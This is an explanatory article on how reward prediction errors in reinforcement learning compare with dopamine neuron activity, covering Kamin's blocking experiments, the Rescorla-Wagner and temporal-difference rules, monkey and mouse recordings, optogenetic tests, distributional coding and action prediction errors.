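# Dopamine prediction errors and AI training objectives: how far the comparison holds

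## Rewards, predictions and prediction errors

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner obtains and the reward it expected. The idea comes from psychology, where it helps explain when animals learn. It is also central to reinforcement learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from reward. Many of the brain's neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, follow a very similar pattern, firing more when a reward exceeds expectation and less when it falls short. AI developers now use reinforcement learning to shape language models, often with human ratings as the source of the reward. People therefore use what dopamine does in animals to argue about how an AI system might go wrong and what might restrain it. Whether these arguments work depends on which parts of the two kinds of learning correspond.

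### The parts of a reward learner

Reward is the number that measures how good an outcome was for the purposes of learning, or the biological counterpart of that number. Value is the total future reward a learner expects from a situation, with later reward usually counting for less. The two can differ. For example, a chess position in the middle of a game brings no reward, but its value is high if it usually leads to a win.

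The policy is the part of a learner that chooses actions. In a language model trained by reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that produces the text. Many learners also have a critic, which estimates value. The training objective, or loss, is the quantity that training is designed to raise or lower. A system with both a policy and a critic normally has a separate objective for each, training the policy to increase total reward and the critic to make smaller prediction errors. The reward prediction error is therefore different from the reward that the policy learns to maximize, though the two are easy to confuse. A policy that collects the largest possible reward every time may produce no prediction error when the reward arrives, because the critic has learned to expect it.

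Learning from reward also differs from supervised learning, in which each example comes with the correct answer (this photograph shows a cat, the next word in this sentence is "rain"). That answer determines how the learner should correct its output. A reward only rates what the learner did. A score of 6 does not show whether a 7 was possible or how to get it, so the learner has to try other actions and compare the results, some of which will be poor. Reward may also arrive late. If a game is won after forty moves, the win alone does not show which moves deserve the credit.

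The boundary is less sharp than it sounds, however, because a critic on its own learns much as a supervised learner does. It makes a prediction, then uses the actual outcome as the right answer. Prediction without any choice of action is the simpler half of the problem, and animal psychologists worked it out first.

### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

For much of the twentieth century, the standard account of Pavlovian conditioning was that an animal learns to respond to a neutral cue, such as a bell, when the cue is paired closely in time with something that matters to the animal, such as food or a shock. The psychologist Leon Kamin found that pairing was not enough. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes hungry rats that pressed a bar for food while, four times a day, a three-minute cue came on and ended in a half-second shock. A rat that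 has learned to fear the cue stops pressing while the cue lasts. Kamin measured this effect by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total number of presses during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the cue had no effect, and a ratio of 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether.

Some of the rats had eight trials in which a light and a noise came on together and ended in shock. When Kamin then presented the light alone, their median ratio was .05, or almost complete suppression. Other rats had the same eight trials after sixteen trials in which the noise alone was paired with shock. Their ratio to the light was .45, close to the .44 of rats that had never been exposed to the light during conditioning, so they had learned almost nothing about the light from the eight trials. Kamin called this effect blocking. An animal learns little or nothing about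 a cue if another cue already predicts the outcome. Swapping the roles of light and noise gave the same result.

The rats did notice the light, contrary to Kamin's original guess that the noise occupied them too much. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last noise trial to .15 on the trial when the light first joined the noise, before the shock on that trial could have taught them anything. Raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes just as the light was introduced restored learning, and the ratio to the light fell to .14. A strong shock was not enough, since rats that received 4 milliamperes from the beginning still showed blocking, with a ratio of .36. The shock had to differ from what the noise had led the rats to expect. Kamin proposed that an animal forms an association only when the outcome surprises it.

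Researchers have repeatedly replicated blocking, with rewards as well as punishments and in human judgments of cause and effect (*Selectivity in associative learning*). It occurs even in insects. In *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, crickets first learned to link a visual pattern with a reward. When an odor later accompanied the pattern, these crickets gained no reliable preference for the odor, but crickets that had earlier received the pattern and the reward separately did.

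Blocking does not always appear. Maes and colleagues reported fifteen experiments that failed to produce it, and they have maintained that the failures are meaningful. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, answered that they had tested a distorted version of the effect, and pointed to how conspicuous and independent their cues were, among other things. Another critic, Soto, noted that many of the fifteen experiments used cues from the same sense, for which several current theories predict weak blocking or none. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* reports another failure, with visual landmarks in a virtual maze, and acknowledges that this may be part of the reason. Kamin himself thought it very probable that the effect needed two cues of roughly equal power, with no carry-over of learning from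 one to the other. The failures therefore look like limits on when blocking occurs, and they do not overturn the rat results.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, then at Yale, turned Kamin's intuition into an equation. As Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, tell the story, they presented it in 1969 at a conference at McMaster University, where Kamin worked, and published it in 1972. In a slightly simplified form it reads:

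ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

Here ΔV is the change in one cue's associative strength, which is how strongly that cue predicts the outcome. The symbol λ stands for the greatest strength the outcome can support, which is higher for a stronger shock. ΣV is the combined strength of all cues present on the trial, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, higher for more conspicuous cues. The term in brackets is the prediction error.

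The model produces blocking because it calculates the error from the summed predictions of all the cues present. Suppose λ = 1 and α = 0.25 for both cues. If light and noise both start at zero, the error on their first joint trial is 1 and each cue gains 0.25. On the next trial the error is 0.5 and each gains 0.125, and the gains keep shrinking until both cues settle at 0.5. If the noise has already reached 1 by itself, the error is 0 from the start and the light gains nothing. But if a stronger shock raises λ to 2 when the light is introduced, the error is again 1 and the light gains 0.25 on its first trial, consistent with what Kamin saw when he changed the shock.

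The equation does not fit Kamin's results perfectly. With a more sensitive test, he found that blocked rats had learned a little about the light, all of it on the first trial with both cues. The equation allows for this only if the noise still fell slightly short of fully predicting the shock. The rule also has larger gaps. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, point out that associative strength has no clear meaning beyond the animal's response, and that the rule cannot explain latent inhibition, in which an animal that has met a cue many times without consequence is slower to learn about it afterwards. The rule also treats a whole trial as a single event, so it cannot describe what an animal expects from one second to the next. Siegel and Allan quote a 1995 assessment that the newer models meant to fix such problems are all highly complex, or have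 at least as many failures of their own, or both.

### The temporal-difference error

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, keeps the idea of learning from error and adds time. It divides experience into a sequence of states, one after another, and gives each state a value. At every step the learner computes the TD error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The reward received on the step is r, V(now) is the value of the state the learner is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the state it enters. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. V(now) is a forecast of all the reward still to come. One step later the learner has some actual reward in hand and a newer forecast of the rest, and δ is the amount by which these together beat or miss the old forecast. The learner then corrects the old forecast by a fraction α of the error:

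V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose a cue is followed, after a delay, by a reward of 1. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and let all values begin at zero. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the state before it never becomes a useful predictor, and that state's value can stay at zero.

On trial 1 the only error occurs at the reward, where it is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The update raises the value of the delay to 0.5. On trial 2 the step from cue to delay produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the delay now has a positive value, and this error raises the value of the cue to 0.25. The reward is partly expected, so the error there is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On trial 3 the onset of the cue produces an error for the first time, 0.25, and the error at the reward has fallen to 0.25.

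| Trial | Error at cue onset | Error from cue to delay | Error at reward | Value of cue afterwards | Value of delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward left out, after long training | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

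With γ = 1, the errors on every rewarded trial add up to 1. Training moves the error earlier without changing its total, and after long training all of it occurs at the cue. The reward is still 1, so a signal that tracked reward would look the same on trial 1,000 as on trial 1, whereas a signal that tracked the TD error would have moved from the reward to the cue. If the experimenter then leaves the reward out, the error at the moment when it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. There is an error even though nothing happens at that moment, because the learner predicted a reward at that particular time.

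The example implicitly assumes that the learner can tell the delay apart from everything else. For a longer delay, most TD models divide the interval into many short states, as though the animal had an accurate internal clock. How well real brains keep time is a separate question.

The formula also explains a case that the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot. Pavlov trained a dog to salivate to a metronome that announced food, and then showed it a black square followed by the metronome but no food. Within ten such trials the dog salivated at the square. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule the square should gain no value, since food never follows it. In the TD formula a rise in value has the same effect as a reward: with r = 0, V(next) = 1 and V(now) = 0, the error is 1 and the square gains value. The metronome meanwhile loses value because food no longer follows it, which is why the effect fades in animals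 if training continues. TD learning also implied that a new cue should escape blocking if it begins before the old cue rather than at the same moment, because the onset of the old cue then counts as an improvement that the new one can predict. Nobody had observed this when the model appeared. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham tested it on rabbits in 1987 and found it.

So far the learner has only made predictions. To choose actions as well, it can use the same error to adjust its policy. A positive error means things went better than the critic expected, so the learner makes the action it took more likely in that situation, while a negative error makes the action less likely. Language model developers often train with a closely related quantity, the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than a baseline expectation.

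### The brain regions involved

Only a few parts of the brain matter for the comparison. The ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. Their fibers run forward to the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions, and especially to the nucleus accumbens in its lower part. Dudhabhate and Costa write that activity resembling a reward prediction error is most evident along this route. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, supports more deliberate decisions. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, helps regulate hunger, thirst and other bodily needs, which helps explain why the same food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one.

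In the 1990s, theorists suggested how these parts might carry out TD learning. The cortex would supply a description of the current situation, the striatum would hold the values, and dopamine would deliver the error that adjusts the connections between cortex and striatum. This hypothesis about wiring was much more specific than the claim that some neurons behave like δ.

### From animal psychology to computing and back

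Reinforcement learning took much of its content from the study of animals. Edward Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes and concluded that actions with satisfying results become more likely, which is still roughly what a policy update does. In 1960, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff independently published essentially the same rule as the Rescorla-Wagner equation, as a way of training simple artificial networks. Programmers know it as the delta rule. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted its evaluation of a position by looking at the positions that came later. From the late 1970s on, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto combined these ideas and developed TD learning both as an algorithm and as a model of conditioning. By the early 1990s, a backgammon program trained with TD learning had reached master strength.

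The link between dopamine and prediction errors began with an experiment on movement. Wolfram Schultz was recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys, hoping to understand Parkinson's disease, when the neurons behaved unexpectedly. *Discovering Dopamine’s Role in Reward Prediction Error* (Gadye, 2021) reports that they fired when the door of a food box sprang open, not when the monkey reached for the food, and fell silent once the monkey was used to the task. The Cambridge psychologist Tony Dickinson pointed Schultz to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Peter Dayan, who was looking for signs of the TD error in real brains, recognized it in Schultz's recordings. Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague published the now-famous version of the comparison in 1997.

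Sutton and Barto built TD learning partly to reproduce what conditioned animals do, so it is not very surprising that the algorithm describes their behavior well. Its agreement with dopamine recordings is more informative because it could easily have failed to appear. Nobody had used such recordings to design the algorithm, and Schultz had not set out to look for a prediction error.

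## How dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors

The recordings that first suggested the comparison came from single neurons in awake monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed about ten years of this work and compared it with a TD model. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and a drop of fruit juice followed. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the burst came at the light instead, and the juice no longer caused one. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, with no other event in between to mark the time. The TD formula gives the same pattern of bursts and drops.

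Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded to rewards with bursts of firing. The bursts were much the same whether the monkey touched a morsel of apple or tasted juice, but a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not produce them. The neurons therefore seemed to broadcast a single number, like the TD error. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal with only this number to learn from might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

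The timing of the signal was precise. When the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, the burst at the juice returned, but firing dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late. The simplest TD model would produce a dip after early juice too, because in that model the light starts a clock that keeps running whatever happens next. Early juice must therefore somehow cancel the expectation. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, also recorded from the ventral tegmental area and the neighboring substantia nigra while monkeys were still learning, and found similar responses in both.

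A signal that only roughly resembles the TD error could still produce bursts and dips in the right places. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a stricter test, in which monkeys worked through a sequence of steps and the chance of reward rose toward the end. The discounted sum of future reward is highest in the middle of this sequence, so the TD error should show a specific rise and fall from step to step. The dopamine responses closely matched that pattern. Studies in other species and with other recording methods have also reproduced the basic finding, which Dudhabhate and Costa consider probably one of the most replicated in neuroscience.

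However, recordings alone cannot show whether the neurons' response to surprises causes the animal to learn. In the model by Schultz and colleagues, dopamine neurons add the reward to a signal for the change in predicted reward. The researchers assumed that this signal is computed elsewhere in the brain, but they had no direct evidence of where it came from.

### Stimulating dopamine neurons

If a dopamine burst acts as a prediction error, an artificial burst should cause learning where none would normally occur. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested this with Kamin's blocking procedure in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013). They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on at an exact moment.

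Over 14 or 15 sessions, rats learned that a sound meant they could get sugar water at a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. In one group, a laser activated dopamine neurons for a second each time the sugar water arrived. A second group received the same stimulation between trials. A third received the laser light with the sugar water but lacked the gene needed to make their dopamine neurons respond to it. A day later, the flashing light came on alone. Rats whose dopamine neurons had been activated with the sugar water went to the port more than rats in either other group.

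The difference was clear on the first test trial, but over all three trials it was only a trend (p = 0.055), so the study's best-known result depends on one trial per rat. In an earlier run without stimulation, Steinberg and colleagues had found ordinary blocking in the three-trial average but not on the first trial.

Their results on negative errors are stronger. Rats normally soon stop visiting the port when plain water replaces the sugar or when nothing comes. Rats that received dopamine stimulation when the sugar failed to arrive kept visiting for longer (p < 0.001 for time at the port in both cases). The next day, without further stimulation, the difference was still there after the test with no reward, but after the test with water it remained only in how quickly the rats reached the port. The stimulation did not keep the rats at their original level in either test, perhaps because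 it did not fully offset the natural dip in dopamine.

Rats will also poke their noses into a hole to receive this kind of stimulation, so it is rewarding in itself, which leaves room for other explanations. The stimulation might have made the sugar water more valuable, but when Steinberg and colleagues paired it with one of two equally liked flavors, the rats did not come to prefer that flavor. It might have made the port attractive, but the rats did not spend more time there before the cue. It is harder to rule out that the rats learned separately that the flashing light predicted the stimulation. Steinberg and colleagues argue that this would need two independent prediction errors, one for each reward, whereas blocking shows that cues presented together compete.

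Silencing dopamine neurons has the opposite effect and mimics a negative error, according to Dudhabhate and Costa. There is therefore good evidence that dopamine bursts and dips cause learning, but it is less certain what the animal learns from them. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three rat experiments in which cues that preceded stimulation gained no value of their own but became linked to the particular events that followed them.

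### The gradual shift from reward to cue

TD learning also predicts that, during training, the error moves from the reward back to the cue through the delay between them. For a long time, researchers looked for this movement in dopamine activity without finding it, and some of their results seemed to count against it. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports recordings from mice in which the response to a predicted reward fell within a single session, while the response to the odor that signaled the reward took weeks to grow. In a simple TD model, both responses depend on the same prediction and should change together.

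Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022) finally observed the shift in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*. *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the study, describes the experiment. Untrained mice smelled an odor and received water after a longer delay than the laboratory had used before, while a fluorescent sensor tracked dopamine in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum. Early in training, dopamine rose shortly before the water arrived. In every mouse, the peak then moved earlier, by an average of about 4 milliseconds per trial. At that rate, a one-second shift takes about 250 trials.

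The shift was faster in experienced mice when an odor that used to mean nothing began to predict water. The shift was harder to see with a completely new odor, because experienced mice already responded a little to any odor, but a second, later peak still moved backward in time. Licking did not explain these results, since it peaked almost 0.9 seconds after dopamine did and its timing did not change consistently.

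Fluorescent sensors react slowly and blur activity over time, which probably helped reveal the gradual shift. In simulations by Amo and colleagues, the blurring made a small moving bump look larger, but it did not create a shift in a model that had none, such as one that corrects all its predictions together at the end of the trial. According to Harvard MCB's *Uchida Lab Connects Machine Learning Theory to Biological Brains*, the team also recorded single neurons under a microscope, so the published study did not rely only on blurred population signals. Earlier failures to find a gradual shift did not refute TD learning, because some versions of it produce none. The new result favors the versions that pass predictions back one step at a time.

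### How the circuit computes the error

To produce a TD error, the brain has to compare its present prediction with the one from a moment ago. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for this step in the loop between dopamine neurons and the nucleus accumbens. Most neurons in the striatum are one of two types, D1 or D2, named after the dopamine receptor they carry.

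Natural rewards set off learning in many parts of the brain at once, so the researchers replaced the reward with laser light. A mouse smelled one of two odors for a second. On 75% of trials with one odor, a laser then activated the dopamine fibers in the mouse's nucleus accumbens, usually after a half-second pause. Nothing followed the other odor. The researchers adjusted the laser for each mouse so that the stimulation matched an 8-microliter drop of water.

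Over up to 30 days of training, dopamine in five mice began to behave like a TD error. It rose at the odor that predicted stimulation, dipped when the stimulation did not come, and responded less to stimulation that the odor had predicted. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no such changes. But the rise at the odor and the dip were each only about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water. Campbell and colleagues think these responses may have been small because the stimulation reached only a small area on one side of the brain, or because natural rewards supply something extra.

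Neurons in the nucleus accumbens also began to fire more to the odor that predicted stimulation. Their firing stayed higher throughout the trial, whereas dopamine rose and then dipped. Value in a TD model similarly rises at the cue and stays high until the reward is due. D1 neurons showed this change, but D2 neurons did not. The D1 neurons also did not respond to the dopamine release itself, as would be expected if their activity represented a prediction of reward.

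Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, found a similar difference between D1 and D2 neurons in mice learning which cue came with a reward. The better a mouse told the cues apart, the more its D1 neurons' responses to them differed, while its D2 neurons changed only modestly. These results only partly agree with those of Campbell and colleagues, because the improvement in D1 neurons came mainly from excitatory responses growing weaker, whereas Campbell and colleagues saw responses to the predictive odor grow stronger.

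The most important experiment tested the opposite direction of influence, from D1 neurons to dopamine. Campbell and colleagues stimulated the D1 neurons directly in mice that had learned nothing about the odors, and measured dopamine. If D1 firing represents value, dopamine should follow γV(next) − V(now) when no reward is present. They used seven patterns of light: one- and two-second bursts at 20 pulses per second, a ramp up to 40 pulses per second, a ramp down from 40, and three-second trains at 5, 10 and 20 pulses per second.

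Dopamine rose when steady stimulation began and dipped when it ended, and both responses were larger for faster trains. The upward ramp produced only a small rise, then a large dip when it stopped. The downward ramp produced a large rise at the start, then a long period below baseline. A signal that tracked only the rate of change of D1 firing would show the same responses, but the long steady trains distinguish it from a TD error. If value stays at 10, its rate of change is zero, but with γ at 0.9 the TD error is 9 − 10 = −1. If value stays at 20, the error is −2. During the long trains, dopamine did settle below baseline, and it settled lower for faster pulses, as a TD error would.

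Campbell and colleagues modeled the step from D1 firing to dopamine with a two-phase filter. The filter calculates dopamine at each moment as a weighted sum of recent D1 activity, with positive weights for the latest activity and negative weights for slightly earlier activity. Dopamine rises when D1 firing starts because all of the activity is recent enough to have positive weights. It dips when the firing stops because the activity still in the sum has only negative weights. During steady firing, both the positive and negative weights contribute, and the dopamine level depends on which contribution is larger.

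The filter performed well on data that the researchers had not used to fit it, with an R² of 0.81 for dopamine release and 0.69 for the firing of individual dopamine neurons, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A model without the TD step did worse, and models that applied the step several times did no better.

The balance between the phases also sets the discount factor. In continuous time, and again without reward, the TD error is

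δ = dV/dt + (ln γ)V

where dV/dt is the rate at which value is changing. If the two phases are equal they cancel during steady firing, the second term disappears, and γ is 1. If the negative phase is larger, γ is below 1. A model with γ fixed at 1 predicted the data clearly worse. The best estimate from the dopamine neurons was about 0.53 per second, which means that a reward one second away counts for 53% of an immediate one and a reward two seconds away for 28%. Two other groups had estimated γ from dopamine neurons in mice at 0.56 and about 0.9. At 0.9, a reward two seconds away would still count for 81%, so the value is far from settled. Campbell and colleagues suggest that this balance may help explain why some animals, and some people, are more impatient than others. They have not yet compared the filter with the choices that animals make.

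D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, yet stimulating them makes dopamine neurons fire, typically within a tenth of a second. The D1 neurons probably silence other neurons that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons. A slower route that inhibits the dopamine neurons could then produce the negative phase, but the exact wiring is unknown. Because the mice had not been trained, the ability to take the difference seems to exist before any learning, and learning only has to supply the values. Stimulating two regions in the upper striatum produced the same two-phase response.

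In one experiment, mice learned that an odor predicted water, and researchers then injected the nucleus accumbens with a drug that quiets neurons. The dopamine response to the odor shrank and the response to the predicted water grew sharply, while the response to unpredicted water stayed the same. Removing part of the prediction from the TD formula would have exactly these effects. The experiment is important because it used real rewards, while the rest of the evidence comes from artificial stimulation.

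In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) reports further limits raised by outside researchers. Kauê Costa noted that the mice changed their facial movements after odor training, but that the experiments did not show any effect on choices. The mice were also awake, so other brain regions may have contributed. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who proposed a rival theory of dopamine, said the results do not completely rule it out. The circuit explains how the brain might compare two predictions, but not how it decides what a reward is worth.

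### Neurons that differ in optimism

The prediction error described so far is a single number that all dopamine neurons share, but research on machine learning suggested another possibility. Standard TD learning estimates the average future reward, which can be misleading. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, give the example of a computer-controlled figure that jumps across a gap and will either land safely or fall, so the average of the two outcomes describes neither. Distributional reinforcement learning instead estimates the range of possible rewards and the probability of each. In programs built on deep neural networks, it can double performance or more.

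The simplest version needs only one change to TD learning. It uses many predictors, and each has one learning rate for positive errors, α⁺, and another for negative errors, α⁻. Suppose that a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A predictor stops moving, on average, when its upward and downward corrections balance:

α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10 × α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

If the learning rates for positive and negative errors are equal, the prediction settles at 5, the true average. If the rate for positive errors is four times as high, it settles at 8, and if it is a quarter as high, at 2. Researchers call these predictors optimistic and pessimistic. A reward of 5 would give the optimistic predictor an error of −3 and the pessimistic one an error of +3. With enough predictors, the spread of their predictions reflects the spread of the rewards.

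Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in earlier recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice. In one task, six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microliters, in random order. For each of 40 dopamine neurons, the researchers found the reversal point, the drop size at which the response changed from a dip to a burst. A 5-microliter drop significantly raised the firing of 13 neurons and lowered that of 10, whereas neurons that shared one prediction should have had about the same reversal point. Reversal points calculated from half of the trials predicted those from the other half (R = 0.58), so the variation was not noise. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired more for the 5-microliter drop and 5 fired less, so differences between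 mice could not fully explain the variation either.

A second task used five other mice and odors that signaled a 10, 50 or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% odor significantly more as they did to the 90% odor (an optimistic response), and 9 responded significantly more as they did to the 10% odor (a pessimistic response). Chance would produce about 3 such neurons in total.

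Distributional learning also predicts that neurons that respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones should have higher reversal points, and Dabney and colleagues found a strong correlation. They then used the reversal points and slopes to reconstruct the rewards that the mice had learned to expect, and recovered a distribution with several peaks, much like the real one. The same procedure did not give this result when applied to a standard TD simulation. The main weakness is that the researchers recorded most of the neurons in different sessions, when a mouse's expectations might have differed. But they found no link between a neuron's optimism and how much the mouse licked in anticipation, and they saw the same diversity in the one case where they had recorded several neurons at once.

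This evidence is persuasive partly for the same reason as the original match between dopamine and the TD error. Computer scientists had developed the algorithm to improve their programs, and it then accounted for differences between neurons that researchers had often dismissed as measurement error. The algorithm does not explain how these differences arise. One proposal, in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, is that they result from how neurons rescale rewards, provided that individual neurons rescale them differently.

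*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later extended the test beyond dopamine to single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These neurons showed the same link between optimism and unequal responses to positive and negative errors. They also differed consistently in how fast they learned from each kind of error, which Dabney and colleagues could not have tested because their mice already knew the task.

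*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* grouped these neurons by the part of the striatum they probably connect to and fitted a distributional model to each group. The models for neurons connecting to the core of the nucleus accumbens, or to the inner part of the upper striatum, estimated rewards more accurately than a model of all the neurons together. The models for two outer parts of the striatum consistently underestimated rewards, so even a fully predicted reward would still release dopamine there.

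## What dopamine does that a single prediction error does not explain

Many dopamine neurons respond to events that have no obvious connection with reward, and some do not respond to reward at all. In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice in a virtual maze. Some neurons responded to things the mice saw, others to movement or to the mental demands of the task. When Engelhard showed him the recordings, Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, assumed that a reward prediction error would explain them, but it did not, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*.

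In 2024, Daw and other members of the team proposed that each neuron does calculate a prediction error, but from only some of the available information. Suppose total value is the sum of two parts, one based on what the mouse sees and one based on how it is moving. A promising visual cue raises the first part from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, a neuron that receives only visual information has an error of 0.3, and a neuron that receives only movement information has an error of 0. The two errors add up to the ordinary TD error, but someone recording from the first neuron alone might think it simply responded to visual cues. Joshua Dudman, who favors a different theory, objects that this model matches the general pattern of the data but not the actual numbers.

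Other findings are harder to fit into a single error about reward. Erin Calipari's group found that both rewards and foot shocks release dopamine, and that new stimuli release the most. Dopamine in the striatum also rises and falls with a mouse's spontaneous movements. Even when the mouse sits still, dopamine fluctuates more than it changes in response to a reward, which would make it difficult for the receiving neurons to learn from dopamine alone. In songbirds, dopamine neurons signal errors in the bird's own singing. But if a female calls back, a male's dopamine neurons respond to her call and stop responding to his song or to water.

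One reply is that dopamine signals many kinds of error, including reward errors. Dudhabhate and Costa think this or something like it will be necessary. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and dopamine contributes to learning even when there is no reward or punishment. A model that tracks several values in parallel can explain the first result, but Dudhabhate and Costa consider the second incompatible with a signal that is only about value.

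### Ramps before an expected reward

Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens can also climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. These ramps, first reported in 2013, are a problem for the basic TD model, as Vijay Mohan Namboodiri explains in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*. A large error late in the approach should raise the value of earlier moments on the next trial. The late error would then shrink, and with enough practice the ramp would disappear. Some researchers concluded that ramps represent value itself rather than an error.

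In 2020, Kim and colleagues tested whether dopamine represents value or a TD error by suddenly moving mice closer to or farther from a reward in virtual reality. If dopamine represented value, a jump forward should have raised it to a new level and kept it there. If it represented a TD error, which depends on the change in value, it should have risen only briefly. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* reports that dopamine rose briefly after forward jumps and dipped briefly after backward ones, as a TD error would.

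TD errors can form a ramp if value rises steeply enough near the reward. With γ = 0.9 and values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at four successive points, the errors between them are 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. But the ramp would not last under ordinary TD learning, which would gradually correct those values. Models with lasting ramps need an extra process that keeps the values from settling. Namboodiri objects that the values are then biased and a separate system has to correct them, so the models lose the simplicity that made TD learning attractive. The ramps therefore fit the formula for the TD error better than they fit the simple learning rule that usually goes with it.

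### Errors about actions

An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes, counted as 1, and how strongly the situation predicted that action. The calculation does not include reward. If a mouse goes left after a certain sound half the time, going left gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left 90% of the time, the error is 0.1.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal of this kind in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on the left or right, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This response shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had made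 the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. Replacing a familiar sound with white noise made the response to the same movement grow again. Rewards larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference.

Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice gradually led them to favor that choice after similar sounds. It did not change the choice on the stimulated trial, and stimulation at the time of the outcome had no effect. The mice also did not prefer a place where they received the stimulation, so it does not seem to have been rewarding.

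A learner that only repeats itself cannot discover which actions bring reward. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only action prediction errors went on choosing at random. Combined with an ordinary reward learner, it learned faster than the reward learner alone, because repetition strengthened choices that reward had already made common. In mice, likewise, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and a consistent effect emerged only after the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that habits form this way, through repetition of choices first learned from reward.

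The recordings have weaknesses. Events in the task explained only about 5.5% of the variation in the tail's dopamine signal, compared with 31% in the ventral striatum. The researchers also excluded eight mice whose signals responded to reward, because they suspected the optical fibers had missed the tail. They checked the fibers' position in six of these mice. The absence of reward responses may therefore partly reflect which mice they kept. The tail also responds to threats such as air puffs and loud noises, possibly through a separate set of neurons.

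### A teaching signal for a deep network

A basic TD model starts with a list of states and only has to learn their values, but an animal new to a task also has to discover which features of the situation matter. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) followed this process in 40 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the center. Thirty mice reached 70% accuracy, typically after 19 days.

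Some mice learned to use both patterns. Others learned to use only one, such as the pattern on the right, and turned the wheel the other way whenever it was absent. This works just as well, because each trial has only one pattern. The side a mouse favored in its first days, before it used the patterns at all, predicted its strategy weeks later.

Dopamine in the outer part of the upper striatum reflected these strategies. In a mouse that used only the right-hand pattern, dopamine rose when that pattern appeared but not when the left-hand one did, even on days when the mouse was equally accurate with both. The water after a left-hand pattern still caused a large dopamine response. A prediction error based on everything the mouse knew would have been similar for both patterns, since the reward was equally likely. The dopamine signal instead resembled an error based only on the patterns the mouse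 had learned to use.

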